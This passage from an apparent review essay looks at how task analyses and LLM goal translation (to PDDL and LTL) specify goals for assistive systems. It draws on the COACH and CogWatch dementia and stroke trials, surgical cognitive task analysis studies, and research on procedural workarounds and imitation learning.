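A language model could turn an ordinary sentence into a formal goal for people who find such goals hard to write. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 a set of 90 goals written by employees of their company, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. The goals came from planning competitions and video games. 45 of them could not be expressed with the predicates and objects provided, and the correct answer was to say so. The models were correct on 92 to 96 percent of the goals.

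The models' most common mistake was to write a goal where none was possible, which each did for two to four of the 45. These errors were few but serious. Suppose someone asks for tea "the way my mother made it", and the household's PDDL files have predicates for milk and sugar but nothing for that. Reporting that the request can't be expressed would prompt a conversation, while writing "milk in tea" would produce a testable goal that isn't what the person asked for. An early version of the instructions led to many more such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

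Schön and colleagues tested newer models on translation into LTL. They counted an answer as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula, and compared two large cloud models with a small translator of their own, which they trained for the purpose and which runs on a Raspberry Pi. The table shows the percentage correct:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
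|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a mobile robot | 91.0 | 88.5 | 80.0 |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shape | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.3 |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

The local translator picks from fixed options, such as whether the instruction contains a place to avoid and which place that is, and a simple program assembles its choices into a formula. The formula is therefore always well formed, but it may describe a different task from the one in the instruction. On the hardest benchmark, one translation in three was wrong.

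Other results are far worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports that language models produce syntactically valid PDDL more than 96 percent of the time, but that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of it has the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap with a small model, Llama 3.1-8B. When the model had no extra training, the planner could read 76.3 percent of its files and solve just 9.7 percent of those. Training on examples raised the share of readable files the planner could solve to 80.1 percent, and letting the model repair its files using the planner's error messages added only 0.6 points.

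These studies used different models and tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. They probably differ partly because some translators had to invent more than others. Balyo and colleagues supplied the predicates and objects and asked only for the goal. The rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions and eleven families of command. Jiang's models also had to write out the objects and the starting facts. A task analysis would make the translator's job more like the rover's, because the analyst has already decided which states matter in that kitchen and what to call them.

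Someone still has to check the translation. Each of these studies had reference answers or an expert, but the survey points out that a new domain has neither, and a particular person's kitchen is a new domain. Finding a plan that reaches the goal isn't enough, since a goal can be solvable and still be wrong. A practical check may be to show the person the goal in words, or the planned actions as Polaris does, and ask whether that is what they meant.

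### What the translation leaves out

Even a correct translation of a task analysis loses some of what people care about, often starting with quality standards. In SC's model, hands become clean when somebody with soapy hands rinses them under a running tap. The model has no variable for how long they rubbed or whether they washed between their fingers, so lathering for two seconds leads to the same state as lathering for 30. An analyst could add a minimum time, but each such standard needs another variable and a sensor to measure it.

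Other omissions are latent goals, which people never mention because they assume that everyone shares them. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) gives the example of fetching something "without waking the baby". Most people who saw a sleeping baby would move quietly without being told, but a robot needs an explicit constraint. As with Annett's plant operators, an interview may not reveal the constraint.

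Leahy and Siu propose robot task analysis to recover some of this. It adapts a short form of cognitive task analysis in which an expert outlines the task in three to six steps, explains what knowledge each step requires, and talks through a difficult case. The designers then draw up a grid with the parts of the robot, such as its motion planner, on one side and common human expectations on the other, for instance that others will move smoothly and look at what they are about to pick up. For each cell, the designers ask whether the robot will meet the expectation, and if it won't, whether they should warn the user. Leahy and Siu have not yet tested the method on a real design project. The grid also leaves out any expectation that nobody thought of, although a standard list should catch the common ones.

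Reasons are harder to add. A hierarchy of goals records some of them, because each subgoal serves the one above it, so a robot can report that it opened a door in order to deliver an item. But the hierarchy gives no reason for the top goal. In the care home, the automaton does not include the reason residents eat in their rooms. A caregiver who found the resident asleep in an armchair could consider the rule's purpose and decide whether to wake them, keep the food warm or make an exception. The robot would wait beside the armchair until someone acknowledged or dismissed the alert.

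## Have assistants built on task analyses helped people?

Unlike SNAP's handwashing model, the older assistant COACH has been tested with people who need help washing their hands. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports an eight-week trial at a long-term care home in Toronto.

### Handwashing with COACH

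COACH divides handwashing into five essential steps: turn on the water, use the soap, rinse, turn off the water and dry. The first two can happen in either order, because the home used liquid soap and nobody had to wet their hands first. A camera over the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel. The system uses a POMDP to choose whether to wait, speak, show a video of the step or call a caregiver. It might first prompt the person to turn the water on, and later suggest turning the silver knobs.

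Six people completed the study, five with moderate dementia and one with severe dementia. Each washed their hands once every weekday, in four blocks of ten washes. In the first and third blocks, a caregiver stayed and helped as she normally would. In the second and fourth, she asked the person to wash their hands, left the room and watched from the hallway. She came back only if COACH called her or if she thought the person needed her, for instance because they were trying to stand up. The table shows the averages per wash, without COACH and then with it:

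| Person | Steps completed alone (of 5) | Caregiver interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 73 | 4.95 → 5.00 | 0.11 → 0 |
| Woman, 87 | 5.00 → 5.00 | 0.15 → 0 |
| Woman, 92 | 4.10 → 5.00 | 1.95 → 0 |
| Man, 81 | 3.60 → 4.53 | 4.10 → 1.33 |
| Woman, 89 | 4.57 → 5.00 | 2.05 → 1.94 |
| Woman, 88 (severe dementia) | 0.38 → 1.33 | 15.19 → 15.56 |

The five people with moderate dementia needed about 60 percent fewer interactions with a caregiver when they used COACH. As a group, they did worse when the researchers took it away and better when it came back, so they probably weren't just getting used to the routine. But nearly all of the reduction came from two people, the 92-year-old woman and the 81-year-old man. Two of the others could already wash their hands with almost no help.

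The 89-year-old woman consistently skipped the soap. She often answered COACH's reminders with "No thank you, I don't want to", though she responded when a person asked her. The results still list her as completing all five steps alone in the COACH blocks, which is hard to reconcile with nearly two caregiver interactions per wash. COACH didn't reduce the caregiver's work for the woman with severe dementia, whose condition worsened during the study.

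How COACH helped is less clear. It gave 299 prompts, 152 of which came when the person had made no mistake. Only 30 of the 147 correct prompts led the person to complete the step. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH's longer waits before prompting may have contributed, because people sometimes resumed the task after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. The caregiver's absence could have had the same effect, since someone watching from a hallway is slower to step in than someone standing at the sink. The study had no block with the caregiver outside and COACH switched off, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

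Most of the mistaken prompts, 107 of them, were to use the soap. In 59 of those cases the person had already finished all five steps and was usually drying their hands. The designers had made COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back to "not washed" so that it could recover from wrongly classifying someone as finished. As a result, people who took a long time to dry their hands were told to use the soap. One woman told COACH to "Shut up". The 81-year-old man followed prompts more readily than anyone else, including the wrong ones, and the caregiver then had to come in and help him find his place. The list of steps correctly specified when the task ends, so the fault lay in the model built on it. Mihailidis and colleagues planned a version that would stop prompting once it assigned a high enough probability to the hands being clean and dry.

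Much simpler devices have also worked. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 scoping review, found 13 studies of prompting technology. In five of them, audio prompts significantly improved how well people with dementia completed tasks such as washing their hands or making coffee. Some of the equipment was a Walkman and a light beam that the person broke by reaching for an object. In *CogWatch*, Jean-Baptiste, Rotshtein and Russell (2016) also note that COACH's POMDP did not significantly outperform simpler rules of thumb in simulated handwashing. A good list of steps and spoken prompts at roughly the right moments may therefore provide much of the benefit. The same paper describes TEBRA, a toothbrushing assistant whose seven users, all with cognitive impairments, completed significantly more steps independently with its prompts.

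### Turning a tea hierarchy into CogWatch

CogWatch is a tea-making assistant for people with apraxia or action disorganisation syndrome after a stroke. These conditions disrupt the use of tools and the order of actions, so a person may switch on an empty kettle or skip a step. The developers began with a hierarchy of subgoals for making tea, as part of an EU project that started in 2011. In *Report on Predictive Models*, Jean-Baptiste, Russell and colleagues explain how they turned the subgoals into a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP is like a POMDP, except that the system takes what it observes to be the true state.

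A state in this MDP is the sequence of subgoals that the person has completed so far, $s = (a_1, \ldots, a_N)$. When the person completes another subgoal *a*, the system checks whether the longer sequence can still lead to the requested tea:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \quad \text{if } s' = (a_1, \ldots, a_N, a) \text{ is a valid sequence}$$

If the sequence isn't valid, the system reports an error. For black tea, any sequence that contains milk is invalid. For white tea, the milk can go in before or after the water.

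Each subgoal also has a cost, which the system uses to work out the best next step from any state. The developers compared two sets of costs on a simulated user built from recordings of 52 healthy and impaired people making tea. One set rewarded only speed, while the other also reflected clinicians' priorities and the ways people usually succeed. When the simulated user followed only one suggestion in five while making black tea, it succeeded 78 percent of the time with the first set, no better than when it ignored all advice, and 90 percent of the time with the second. Advice seems to work better when it fits what people would do anyway, but this result is partly built into the simulation, because the simulated user falls back on recorded habits whenever it ignores a suggestion.

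Tests with real patients revealed more problems. In *Report on Healthcare Evaluation*, Hazell, Worthington and colleagues describe testing the first prototype with five stroke patients in Birmingham and eight in Munich. CogWatch used sensors on the objects to detect what the person was doing, and only about half of its cues were correct. It crashed before one of the Birmingham patients could start. The other four made 15 recorded errors, and CogWatch successfully cued six of these. It could not recognise some mistakes, such as putting two teabags in one cup or pouring water from the cup into the sugar bowl. All four patients still said that it had helped and that they would try it at home. They may have wanted to be kind to the researchers they had just spent a session with, so the error counts are better evidence than these ratings.

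Jean-Baptiste, Russell and colleagues (2017) later asked 12 stroke survivors to complete tea-making tasks with and without CogWatch. According to Howe and colleagues, the participants succeeded 68 percent of the time without it and 96 percent with it. This is a large improvement in how often people ended up with the right tea, but the test only shows what they can do while the system is helping them.

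### The randomised trial

Howe and colleagues ran a trial in 2014 to find out whether people also learn from CogWatch. They enrolled 29 stroke survivors with mild cognitive impairments, most of them several years after the stroke, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first group had five weekly one-hour sessions of making tea with CogWatch and, after a two-week break, five weekly sessions of stepping in time to music. The second group did the same in reverse order. Stepping served as the control because it involved the same number of sessions in the same place but was unlikely to improve people's tea-making.

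In each session, people made eight cups of tea: two black, two black with sugar, two with milk, and two with milk and sugar. CogWatch gave a cue if they pressed a help button, did nothing for 30 seconds or made an error. The cue was a short video with a spoken instruction for the most probable next step, which the developers had estimated from healthy people making tea. If someone forgot the milk, CogWatch reminded them only at the end. If they added sugar that the recipe didn't call for, it told them so and ended the attempt.

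Everyone also made eight cups without help at four assessments. Two assessors counted the errors on video without knowing which assessment they were watching. The analysis covered 25 people, including three who dropped out, whose missing results the researchers estimated. Errors fell significantly more after tea training than after stepping. People also took about 16 seconds less per cup after tea training, while their times barely changed after stepping. At the final assessment, 7 to 15 weeks after the tea training, people made 25 percent fewer errors and took 18 percent less time than before training. Arm function and grip strength had not improved significantly, so general physical recovery probably doesn't explain the gains.

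These numbers warrant caution. Errors also fell after stepping, by a bit more than a third as much, perhaps because the assessments were themselves practice. By the final assessment everyone had done both kinds of training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The statistical tests also appear to use 100 cases, from 25 people times four kinds of tea. One person's four teas are not independent, so the published p-values are probably too low. The researchers registered the trial only in 2019.

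Non-recoverable errors, such as adding unwanted sugar, did not fall significantly. CogWatch ended the attempt after each such error, so people had no chance to practise the rest of the task correctly. Omitted steps were the only kind of error that didn't become less common. People may have had little reason to remember every ingredient, because CogWatch always reminded them of a missing one at the end. For people with more severe impairments, Howe and colleagues recommend testing errorless learning, in which the system cues each step before the person can get it wrong.

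Tea training also made no significant difference to how well people did a harder task. At the assessments, they had to make two different teas at the same time, one with lemon and a sugar cube and the other with milk and two sweeteners. Most of the steps are the same as for a single cup, but people also have to divide their time between the two. CogWatch had never trained them to do this, and they may not learn it from making one cup at a time.

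In this trial, an experimenter watched the person on a video feed and pressed a button for each action. The trial therefore tested CogWatch's task model with a human doing the recognition, and it provides no evidence that CogWatch could guide someone alone in their kitchen. The assessors also saw four kinds of error that were missing from CogWatch's table, so the system could not have given a specific cue for any of them, however well the experimenter watched.

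### How many prompts do people need at home?

A home assistant also has to suit people who need different amounts of detail. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (Cannings, Brookman and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments conducted with an iPad in Australian homes. In the first, 11 people responded to prompts for simple actions such as drinking water. Spoken instructions worked significantly better than symbolic sounds or silence. Whether the screen showed text, an icon or a photograph made little difference.

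In the second experiment, nine people washed their hands and made sandwiches with one, three or seven prompts. The single handwashing prompt was "Wash and dry your hands", while the longest version went from turning on the tap to turning it off. Care partners, mostly spouses and adult children, judged whether each prompt was useful, meaning that the person had completed or approximated the action:

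| Task | 1 prompt | 3 prompts | 7 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands | 82% | 88% | 92% |
| Making a sandwich | 82% | 79% | 87% |

The differences were not statistically significant, but care partners were less likely to give the person direct instructions when the task had more prompts, so the extra detail seemed to make people more independent.

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. One person left the tap dripping when given a single prompt. When given seven, some people washed more thoroughly or put more fillings in the sandwich, but others got ahead of the instructions and had to wait. Annett's advice that the depth of an analysis should depend on who will do the task applies here. An assistant could store the full hierarchy and prompt each person at the level they need, since "wash your hands" and "put soap on your hands" are both goals within it.

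People also had trouble starting tasks. In the third experiment, 17 people had a colouring task with six prompts and an alert that signalled when to begin. They started by themselves in only 43 percent of sessions, according to independent raters who watched the videos. Adding a spoken instruction or a flashing screen to the alert made no difference. In Annett's terms, dirty hands and a tap that is off are inputs, but for someone with dementia they may not activate any goal. An assistant can therefore still need another person to start the task, even when its task analysis describes every step correctly.

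### Did the assistants have the right goals?

Researchers designed these trials to test whether people improved, so the trials only partly test whether the goals were well specified. COACH provides the best evidence that different checkers can reach the same verdict. A second rater scored a fifth of the data, and the two raters agreed almost perfectly on which steps people had completed alone (Cohen's kappa was 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less on the number of caregiver interactions (0.69), partly because a spoken prompt followed by a gesture could count as one interaction or two.

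Other judgements were less reliable. In the colouring experiment, care partners reported that people had started by themselves in 63 percent of sessions, while independent raters reported 43 percent. In the CogWatch trial, both assessors scored 112 of the videos, and their error counts had a correlation of 0.82. This doesn't show that they would have given the same verdict on a particular cup, because a correlation can be high even if one assessor always finds two more errors than the other.

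It is also doubtful that people's goal was to avoid the errors CogWatch tracked. Before training, the most common recoverable error was continuing an action for too long, such as stirring for more than ten seconds. Clinicians have good reason to track this, because it can be a symptom of the disorder. But someone who stirs for 15 seconds still gets the tea they asked for, so fewer errors of this kind don't necessarily mean better tea. The success rate in the 12-patient test comes closer to measuring what Annett means by a goal.

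The Birmingham prototype test shows that a clear goal may not be the one the user wants. Hazell and colleagues had each patient make a tea that differed by one ingredient from the one they preferred. One man who normally took milk was supposed to make black tea with sugar, and he twice added milk. This was a mistake in the test but would have been right at home. CogWatch has a screen where people choose their tea, which solves this problem as long as they choose the one they want.

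Speed is another doubtful measure. *Enhancing prompt perception in dementia* (2024) points out that making tea can be a leisure activity or a chore, depending on what it means to the person. Someone who enjoys making tea may not care about saving 16 seconds, and neither COACH's nor CogWatch's trial measured enjoyment. Two of the 13 prompting studies in the scoping review looked for signs of happiness, and both found significantly more after people completed an activity with prompts.

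## How much of real work does a task analysis capture?

Assessors in the CogWatch trial saw four kinds of error that were missing from the system's error table. Gaps like these can start before anyone writes software, because analysts learn much of what they know about a task by asking experts, who leave a lot out. Most measurements of these omissions come from surgery, where researchers have compared what surgeons say about a procedure with longer lists of what it involves.

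### What experts leave out

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) studied how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis (CTA). They conducted a CTA with three more surgeons and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps: 14 items of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

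While teaching, the experts left out 71 percent of the knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. Only 13 percent of the time did they explain how to perform an action rather than just name it. In the interviews, they covered 44 percent of the list when they first described the procedure without help, and structured questions raised this to 66 percent.

The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. An expert no longer attends to each step, so they can't easily recall it. But a teacher might also leave things out to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, tried to rule this out with three colorectal surgeons who were teaching colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to add anything they had missed. The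 table shows how much of the checklist each surgeon covered while teaching:

| Surgeon | Said what to do | Explained how | Mentioned the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The last column is approximate, because the paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of having trauma surgeons describe how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery, in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview. The surgeons who worked from memory alone left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions, while the CTA account was about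 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others. Because only one surgeon had a CTA interview, the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the surgeon.

These percentages depend on the list the researchers chose as the standard. They built the lists largely from interviews, so a surgeon can "omit" a step that only their colleagues take. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) used CTA to list the steps of several basic surgical skills, and all three of their surgeons agreed on only 30 to 48 percent of each skill's steps. Suppose three surgeons each name ten steps, five that they share and five that nobody else mentions. The merged list has 20 steps, so each surgeon has left out half of it, even if each gave a complete account of their own method.

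The colonoscopy checklist has other weaknesses. It was supposed to contain only essential steps, but it labels one "optional". It also includes obtaining consent and checking that the equipment works, which a teacher might consider too obvious to mention. One analyst compiled the list from the same three surgeons, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced a different one. The true omission rate could also be higher than the studies found, because a step that every interviewee forgot would not be on the list.

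The exact percentages deserve little weight, but experts clearly leave things out. The rise from 44 to 66 percent is hard to dismiss, because the surgeons themselves supplied the extra steps when asked the right questions. A designer who bases an assistant on one expert's unprompted account will probably miss a large part of the task. SNAP's analysts partly avoided this problem by working from videos of people doing the task, but a video doesn't show which decisions a person is making.

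### What a list of steps leaves out

An analyst can list every step and still miss much of the work. In *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, Dias, Zenati and colleagues started from an HTA of heart bypass surgery with 14 steps and 65 substeps. They filmed one operation, cut the recording into a clip for each step, and showed the clips to nine experts: three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. For each step, an interviewer asked about decisions, critical communications, possible problems and ways to prevent or solve them.

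The interviews added 137 items: 33 decisions, 23 communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. For example, taking the patient off the heart-lung machine has six substeps in the HTA. It also involves five decisions and three critical communications. All nine experts mentioned the decision about when to stop the machine, and they rated taking the patient off it among the most mentally demanding steps in the operation.

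The figure of 137 probably exaggerates what HTA misses. Dias and colleagues kept every item that anyone mentioned, and counted one safety check as both a communication and a strategy. The original HTA was also simple, with only two levels of steps. A fuller analysis would have included some of the decisions among the inputs and feedback of its operations. For example, "When should we stop the heart-lung machine?" is a question about an input. But an HTA has no such place for pitfalls and strategies.

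The balance was similar for a much shorter procedure. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* (Riggle, Wadman and colleagues, 2013) presents a checklist of 29 steps and 39 decision points for inserting a central line, a catheter that goes into a large vein. The researchers interviewed one doctor for two and a half hours, surveyed 13 others, and had three more check the list while performing the procedure on a mannequin.

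The checklist has at least six more steps than published versions. Three of the additional steps involve opening kits and arranging equipment, and another is returning the patient from a head-down position at the end. Checking for paired actions would have shown that this return step was missing, since an earlier step tilts the patient. The analyses of tea and coffee had similar gaps.

Many of the decision points would fit in HTA's feedback column. When the doctor puts the needle into the vein, for instance, one cue is to identify venous blood flowing back. But another is to "determine needle angle to use", which doesn't specify the angle. Riggle and colleagues wrote the list for doctors who already know the procedure and need help teaching it, so these reminders can be brief. A robot would need to get the missing values elsewhere.

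Adding more steps wouldn't necessarily solve this. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* divides one airway procedure into 395 subgoals, and notes that experienced learners may not need detail on steps such as hand hygiene. The number of subgoals therefore depends partly on the intended reader, and there is no natural total to use in measuring how much of a task an analysis captures.

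Some knowledge is also hard to put into steps. The colonoscopy checklist includes "Get rid of loops in sigmoid", which means straightening the instrument where it has bent inside the lower colon. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recorded 20 endoscopists thinking aloud during real procedures and interviewed nine of them afterwards. One noticed a loop when the image on the screen stopped moving in step with the instrument. Another could feel the loop come out, saying "it goes clunk". The endoscopists also recognised where they were in the colon from the shape of its folds or the blue tinge of the liver through its wall. The resulting framework has 27 kinds of knowledge, skill and attitude, many of which apply throughout the procedure rather than to any one step.

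A task analysis of shared work needs more than one list of steps. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analyses vertebroplasty, in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. The surgeons had 21 substeps and the nurses 20, of which they shared 18. The anaesthetists had 22, but shared only five with either group. While the surgeon finds the entry point and prepares the cement, the anaesthetist mostly monitors vital signs. A single list based on the surgeon's actions would make the anaesthetist seem idle.

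In *Misalignment of Cognitive Processes within Cardiac Surgery Teams*, Harari, Dias and colleagues reanalysed the bypass interviews and found that surgeons and anaesthesiologists differed most when the team clamped the aorta and when the surgeon joined the blood vessels. Their score is the difference in how often the two groups mentioned something, so it can't distinguish a misunderstanding from a sensible division of labour. Either way, an assistant on such a team would need to know whose goals it is tracking.

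### When people depart from the procedure

Analysts often begin with written procedures, but the way people actually do a job, called work as done, can differ considerably from them. McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety management systems and safety culture in aircraft maintenance organisations*, gave questionnaires to technicians at four companies as they finished a task. In 34 percent of the 286 responses, the technician reported not following the official procedure. The most common reasons were that there was an easier way (45 percent) or a quicker one (43 percent). Some technicians may have hidden a violation, so the true rate could be higher.

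Observers have found even higher rates in hospitals. Some hospitals have nurses scan barcodes to check that each patient gets the right medicine. According to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of 5,793 observed administrations.

These figures suggest how wrong an assistant could be if its designer relied on the manual. They don't measure the accuracy of task analyses, because a procedure only tells people how to do the work, and a good analyst would also watch them do it.

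Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, examined how much these departures matter. Observers in 16 English hospital trusts compared 2,008 infusions with the prescription and local policy. They rated each departure by how likely it was to harm the patient, calling the minor ones discrepancies and the more serious ones errors. They found discrepancies in 53 percent of infusions and errors in 11.5 percent, but only 23 infusions, or 1.1 percent, had an error they considered potentially harmful.

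An assistant that raised an alert at every departure would therefore have flagged at least 46 infusions for each potentially harmful one. The most common departure was failing to label the tubing as the hospital required, which happened in more than a quarter of infusions. Some nurses objected to labelling equipment that they would soon throw away.

Similar actions could also count as a departure in one hospital but not in another, because the rules differed. Nurses often flush a line with fluid to clear it. Thirteen flushes without a prescription were acceptable because local policy allowed them, but flushes made up almost half of the 76 infusions that the observers classed as unauthorised.

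Some departures helped patients. When no doctor was available, nurses gave fluids that nobody had prescribed yet. They also slowed an infusion to keep a line open for the next one, and corrected prescription errors.

One correction went badly because the prescription, though correct, left out the doctor's reason. The doctor had prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly, and had recorded this decision in notes that the nurses had not read. The nurses assumed that the three hours was a mistake and gave the drug in the usual three to five minutes.

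A departure from a step is an error if it defeats the step's purpose, but it can be the right choice if following the step would defeat that purpose. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) can help tell these cases apart because it places each subgoal under a larger goal. For example, if a nurse pauses an infusion to give an antibiotic through the same line, the patient may still receive everything they need. A change in the antibiotic's speed is harder to judge, because the goal "the patient receives the antibiotic" is met at either speed. The analysis would need another condition, such as a rate that is safe for this patient's kidneys.

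Safety specialists also have good reason to worry about departures from procedure, which the Flight Safety Foundation describes as a leading cause of maintenance-related aircraft accidents. That description alone doesn't show how dangerous a typical departure is. If technicians depart from procedure in a third of all tasks, about a third of accidents would follow a departure even if departures did no harm. To show that departures raise the risk of an accident, investigators would need to find that they are more common before accidents than in ordinary work.

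McDonald and colleagues also found that managers and technicians disagreed about what procedures are for. Technicians believed that they were responsible for the aircraft's safety and that procedures supported their judgement. Managers expected technicians to follow procedures exactly, although many acknowledged that production would be severely delayed if everyone did. Departing from procedures gets the work done, but once an unofficial method becomes routine, nobody examines whether it is safe.

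Written limits help only in the cases they cover, even when a machine checks them. Eleven of the 16 trusts that Lyons and colleagues studied had "smart" pumps, which compare an infusion rate with preset limits for each drug. The error rate was 10.3 percent with these pumps and 10.8 percent with ordinary ones. For a third of the infusions on smart pumps, the pump's library of limits had no suitable entry, so the pump could not check the rate. The study was too small to rule out a benefit from smart pumps, particularly for rare and serious errors.

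Routines can also make it easier to adapt. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, Olin, Klinga and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine anaesthesia nurses and six anaesthesiologists at three Finnish hospitals about ordinary but complex situations. One anaesthesiologist had been annoyed that the staff always did things the same way, but came to think standardisation was much safer. A nurse described routines as the foundation for everything else, because "you can always build on them" when something unexpected happens.

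The number of steps is a poor guide to where such adaptation matters. Olin and colleagues cite earlier research that counted 73 steps in putting a patient under anaesthesia and 16 in keeping them there. During the second phase, a typical error was to miss information and respond too late. An anaesthesiologist may therefore be doing difficult work while taking few of the actions that a task analysis would list. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023) reports an analysis of 64 interviews, which found that anaesthesiologists also differed in how they interpreted and managed the same simulated case.

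### Should an analyst describe steps or constraints?

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that the gap between plans and work is unavoidable. In her view, people use plans as resources when they act, but the plans don't determine what they do. A canoeist may study a set of rapids and decide to keep left at the first drop, but once in the water, they respond to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan is still useful because it puts them in a good position to use that skill.

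Suchman's main case was a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it inferred what people were doing from the few events it could detect, such as a button press. When people misunderstood an instruction but still produced the event specified in the plan, the system moved on to the next instruction. An observer in the room could easily see that they were confused. An assistant with a perfect list of steps could fail in the same way if it had too little evidence of what the person was doing.

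In *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999), Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied control rooms, proposed describing the constraints on work instead of listing its steps. Vicente compared a list of steps to directions and a description of constraints to a map. Directions are easier to follow, but a map lets the traveller find another route when a road is closed. In a power plant, the constraints include physical laws, the capacity of the equipment and the limits of safe operation. Operators can choose any actions that respect these constraints, including ones that no analyst anticipated.

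Vicente also tells a story about nuclear plant operators whose evaluators criticised them for departing from procedures in a simulator. The next time, the operators followed the procedures exactly and got stuck in a loop. The evaluators then criticised them for "malicious procedural compliance". For the procedures to work, the operators apparently had to know when to stop following them.

Defenders of HTA can reply that its goals are states and its plans can branch, so it was never meant to be a fixed routine. In the tea HTA, a broken kettle makes subgoal 1.2, "the water has boiled and the kettle is off", impossible, but somebody can still meet the subgoal above it, "boiled water is ready", with a saucepan. An assistant that understands the hierarchy can move up a level and look for another method, while one that stores only the bottom level has to stop.

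This reply answers much of Vicente's objection, although it depends on how well the analyst wrote the higher goals. HTA does not require the analyst to list everything the equipment makes possible, so the assistant may not learn from the analysis that a saucepan would also work. Miller and Vicente (2001) applied both approaches to the same simulated process plant and concluded that they were complementary, because each identified information the other missed.

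Constraints also have a drawback, because they don't specify what to do next. The stroke survivors who used CogWatch needed a cue for the next step, and a full description of what is physically possible in a kitchen would not have helped them. Constraints may be easier for a robot to use. A designer can write "the kettle never boils dry" in temporal logic, and it is true or false whatever method the robot chooses.

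Suchman's argument is harder to answer when people work out their goals as they go. Someone who discovers that the milk has gone off may decide that black tea would be fine. That cup would fail the original test, even though the person is happy with it. A designer could let the person change the goal partway through, but the assistant would then need to recognise the change, which is difficult because a person who gives up on milk takes the same actions as one who forgets it.

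### Skills that experts cannot describe

Imitation learning seems to avoid many of these problems, since nobody has to explain the task. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and the surgeons are a good example. They rarely explained how to perform a step, but a recording of the procedure would include the movements for every step they took. Zupanc and colleagues describe endoscopists steering the tip of the instrument with the left hand while twisting and pushing the shaft with the right. This would be extremely difficult to write down as rules, and copying is a much more promising way to teach it to a robot.

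But the recording has to include the right information. A camera can show that the image on one endoscopist's screen has stopped moving in step with the instrument, but recording the "clunk" that another endoscopist feels when a loop comes out would require a force sensor.

Demonstrations also rarely show why someone took a step. One item on the colonoscopy list is to determine how far the surgeon can push without causing harm. A smooth demonstration shows a safe amount of pressure, but it doesn't show where the danger begins or what would have made the surgeon stop. Decisions not to act are even harder to observe, because a surgeon who considers a biopsy and decides against it looks the same as one who never thought of it.

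A learner can therefore copy an action but attribute it to the wrong cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings from this car can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. When the network drives, it relies on the light to decide when to brake, but the light comes on only after it has braked.

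The nurses who gave the antibiotic too quickly made a related mistake, following the usual practice in a case where the reason for it no longer applied. A robot that learned from hundreds of ordinary infusions might do the same. It would also learn from the workarounds, with no way to tell from the recordings which ones helped patients and which merely saved time.

More varied demonstrations can reduce these problems. If the recordings included many patients with poor kidney function, along with their test results, a network could learn to give them the drug more slowly. But somebody first has to realise that kidney function matters, and experts often mention such things only when an interviewer asks. Their explanations may also be wrong, since skilled people, like Annett's plant operators, don't always know which cue they are using.

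The case for imitation is strongest for movements and weakest for judging whether the result is acceptable. An endoscopist may be unable to explain how they steer the endoscope around a bend, but can still say that they must inspect the whole lining of the colon on the way out. An analyst can write that down as a goal without describing any hand movements. When the standard is also tacit, as in recognising that a patch of tissue looks abnormal, specifying the goal is harder, and the written goal may have to refer to an expert's judgement.

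### Can an incomplete analysis still be useful?

If CTA recovers knowledge that ordinary teaching leaves out, people who learn from it should perform better. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants to find out. They measured the benefit as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation:

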